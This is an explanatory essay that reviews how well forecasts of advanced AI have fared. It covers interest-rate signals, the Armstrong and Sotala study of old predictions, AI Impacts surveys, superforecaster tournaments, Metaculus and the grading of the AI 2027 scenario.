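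The economist Caleb Maresca's models suggest that transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households that own more wealth when transformative AI arrives control more of its labour. Households therefore compete to save beforehand and will lend only at a rate that matches what they could earn by investing, so one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), divides the gains among households differently, and the safe rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

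Chow and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions. If AI created new goods that people badly wanted, such as treatments for ageing, money would still be valuable in a rich future and people would have no reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that "economic growth" is not a single thing, so its effect on rates is unclear.

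A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* argues that technology companies are borrowing so much to build data centres that they are driving up rates. Such heavy borrowing would raise rates even if lenders expected only ordinary, profitable AI products.

Market prices also reveal investors' timelines only if investors connect AI with interest rates. In a February 2026 poll cited in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the natural rate. Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of the effect. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, while the views of Chair Kevin Warsh imply that AI would lower it. Two investors with the same timeline could therefore take opposite positions in the bond market.

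## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nearly every group of forecasters has a stake in the answer, and many rely on one another. A record of accurate forecasts would still be a reason to trust some of them. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of the predicted dates have already passed.

### Ninety-five old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of earlier AI forecasts. It used 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected from literature dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought the odds were even, if they gave one.

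Many predictions put AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. One possible explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for a failed prediction to embarrass them before they retire. The data did not fit another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

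Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had tended to put AI the same number of years away as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else, and that newer predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding about experts to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Moravec and Kurzweil, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by each person's field.

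| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups had different expectations, but the table can't show which group was more accurate because most of the dates were still in the future.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions from the collection, after AI Impacts removed duplicates and survey averages and added some missing entries. People who made predictions before 2000 thought AI was about as many years away as people who made them later. This is a bad sign, because if forecasters say "in 30 years" in both 1980 and 2010, their answer depends more on what sounds reasonable than on the state of AI.

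However, the failed predictions don't show that forecasters are generally too optimistic. Someone who predicted AGI by 1990 was wrong as soon as 1991 began, but nobody can tell that a prediction was too late until AGI arrives. The median of Armstrong's single-year figures is 2030 in both versions of the collection, so if AGI arrives at about that time, the median prediction will have been right.

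### Famous mistakes by insiders

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He was at least four decades too early. Other insiders have been too pessimistic about their own work. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, though the brothers flew in 1903.

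People repeat these stories because the forecasts were so wrong, so the stories are useless as a sample. Suppose 1,000 scientists each make a forecast about their own field, and ten of the forecasts are decades too early and ten are decades too late. A writer could use the first ten to argue that insiders exaggerate, or the second ten to argue that they lack imagination, without learning anything about the other 980.

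Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases in more depth, including the original Dartmouth workshop and Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. But they too chose their cases partly for their fame.

Reviews that score many published forecasts by the same rules are more informative. In a 2013 article, *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave more accurate dates than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of predicted events that happened, so experts seemed better at judging whether something would happen than when.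 The forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so the results don't support routinely moving AI dates ten years earlier or later.

Grace and colleagues suggested that extrapolation might work for AI because computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have all improved at a surprisingly regular rate over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are hard to predict.

### The survey milestones

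The AI Impacts surveys provide a better test than scattered public statements, because hundreds of researchers answered the same questions about 32 specific tasks. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 answers six and a half years later. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and that ten were.

The forecasters' squared-error score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to come 1.5 times sooner (about 0.29), so they judged the general speed of progress well.

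The respondents were better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance (ten out of 32) would have matched their score of 0.21. That person would have needed to know the total in advance, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities slightly worsened the respondents' score. Still, the respondents succeeded mostly by getting the total right. According to Levermore, AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

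The grading also involved judgment. Levermore thought that between seven and 15 tasks might count as achieved. In February 2023 he decided that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, but Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, concluded that it reached that standard that same year.

Alexander also found the 2016 forecasts accurate: AI achieved six tasks before the median date and six after it. But when AI Impacts asked new respondents about the same tasks in 2022, their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine tasks came sooner than their median dates and none came later. AI had already achieved some of the nine before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five tasks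 that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds right. The 2016 answers fit this explanation, since 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. By 2022, the forecast date for the typical task had moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. A habit of answering "five to ten years" worked in 2016, when many of these tasks were that far off, and failed in 2022, when some were only months away. The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may therefore have been partly luck.

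The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2016, respondents' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 easily meets that standard, although a mathematician guided the work.

### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct comparison between subject experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute was grading its own tournament, but results on public tests leave little room for favouritism.

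| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

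The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability. All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are not independent tests. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but it would mostly count the same surprise four times.

The specialists' advantage disappeared when the institute looked at other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the climate specialists. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The AI specialists had also expected more progress than the superforecasters, but in their field those higher expectations proved more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

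In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate but still did not clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions suited the rule because they were about slow trends or rare events that did not occur.

The institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI's performance on tests. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The forecast for 2030 was still met about five years early, but the advance was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

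In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. By November the 80% horizon was probably five or six hours, well above both medians, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

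Metaculus users have a longer record. Metaculus reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 about dates or quantities, and found that its users clearly beat naive methods on both. Alexander cites an outside analysis by Vasco Grilo, which found that the site's forecasts improved on Laplace's rule of succession by 0.88 points for AI questions and 1.25 for questions in general. The margin may be smaller for AI because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or because Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

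### Forecasting a breakthrough

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work, which people can predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new insight. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind. They thought mathematicians were right not to guess when someone would prove it, and that its age suggested a proof was not close.

By 2026, people were guessing when a famous math problem would be solved. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected no solution before 2035. In October, Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050. Levent Alpöge released the proof a month later.

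The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The Metaculus question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof.

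None of these people was strictly wrong, because someone who gives 60% by 2040 might give 5% by the end of 2026, and events with a 5% chance do happen. But Tao had the latest evidence and knew the problem and the tools about as well as anyone, and even his forecast was of little use a month ahead. If AGI depends on a few insights of this kind, the people closest to the work may have very little warning.

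### How AI 2027 is doing

A detailed scenario is easier to check than a single date, because its early chapters describe events that should happen soon. The *AI 2027* forecasters compare the scenario's pace with that of real events. At 65% of the scenario's pace, changes it places within one year take about 18 months.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* arrived at that figure of 65% in February 2026. Counting each prediction equally would instead give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule.

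Individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

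In August the forecasters raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow. They also conceded some clear misses. In the scenario, China has merged its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on their chosen survey measure.

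The forecasters are grading their own predictions, using measures they chose. Their median dates were always later than the scenario's, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean their forecasts failed. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This calculation assumes that the later chapters will be as accurate as the earlier ones. The chapters for 2025 and 2026 mostly continue trends that many people expected to continue, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the disputed part that follows, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

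An outsider did a similar check of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade away.

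### Capabilities and their effects

In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted AI's test scores and real-world effects for 2025. Most expected AGI soon. Epoch AI and the survey's organisers report the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
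| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly good, with errors in both directions, but the forecasts of effects were much worse. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure for revenue, which explains only part of the error. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, while many participants assumed it would double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

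Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people usually expect the opposite mistake. Dwarkesh Patel, for example, had said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines do. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel, except on revenue.

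Revenue records what customers pay, not what they produce, so in that respect it is a poor measure of usefulness. Companies can buy a lot of AI before they learn to get much from it. A superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that capabilities charge quickly and society discharges slowly. He was discussing self-driving cars, which need approval city by city.

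AI's effects also depend on decisions that can't be predicted from trends in test scores. Survey participants gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how well its models could persuade people, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the forecast couldn't be scored. They gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons, and it did. Some had expected OpenAI to avoid reporting such a result.

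### From test scores to AGI

Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that experts are usually most accurate when they soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast AGI get no such feedback. People who forecast test scores each year do, but only on their skill at forecasting test scores, and Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

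The limited evidence suggests only a weak connection between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. In the 2024 survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, including risks from AI.

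Two people can also agree about every test score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree mainly about how much a high score means. If Erdil is right that tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful, models could get full marks on all of them years before AGI. Understanding AI makes a similar point about mathematics, suggesting that AI might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. More accurate forecasts of test scores can't settle the disagreement about what high scores mean, but forecasts of what AI will do in ordinary jobs could, if both sides made them in advance.

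The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he has, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the two groups' probabilities for that outcome, 91% and 99%, will be too close to show which group understood AI better.
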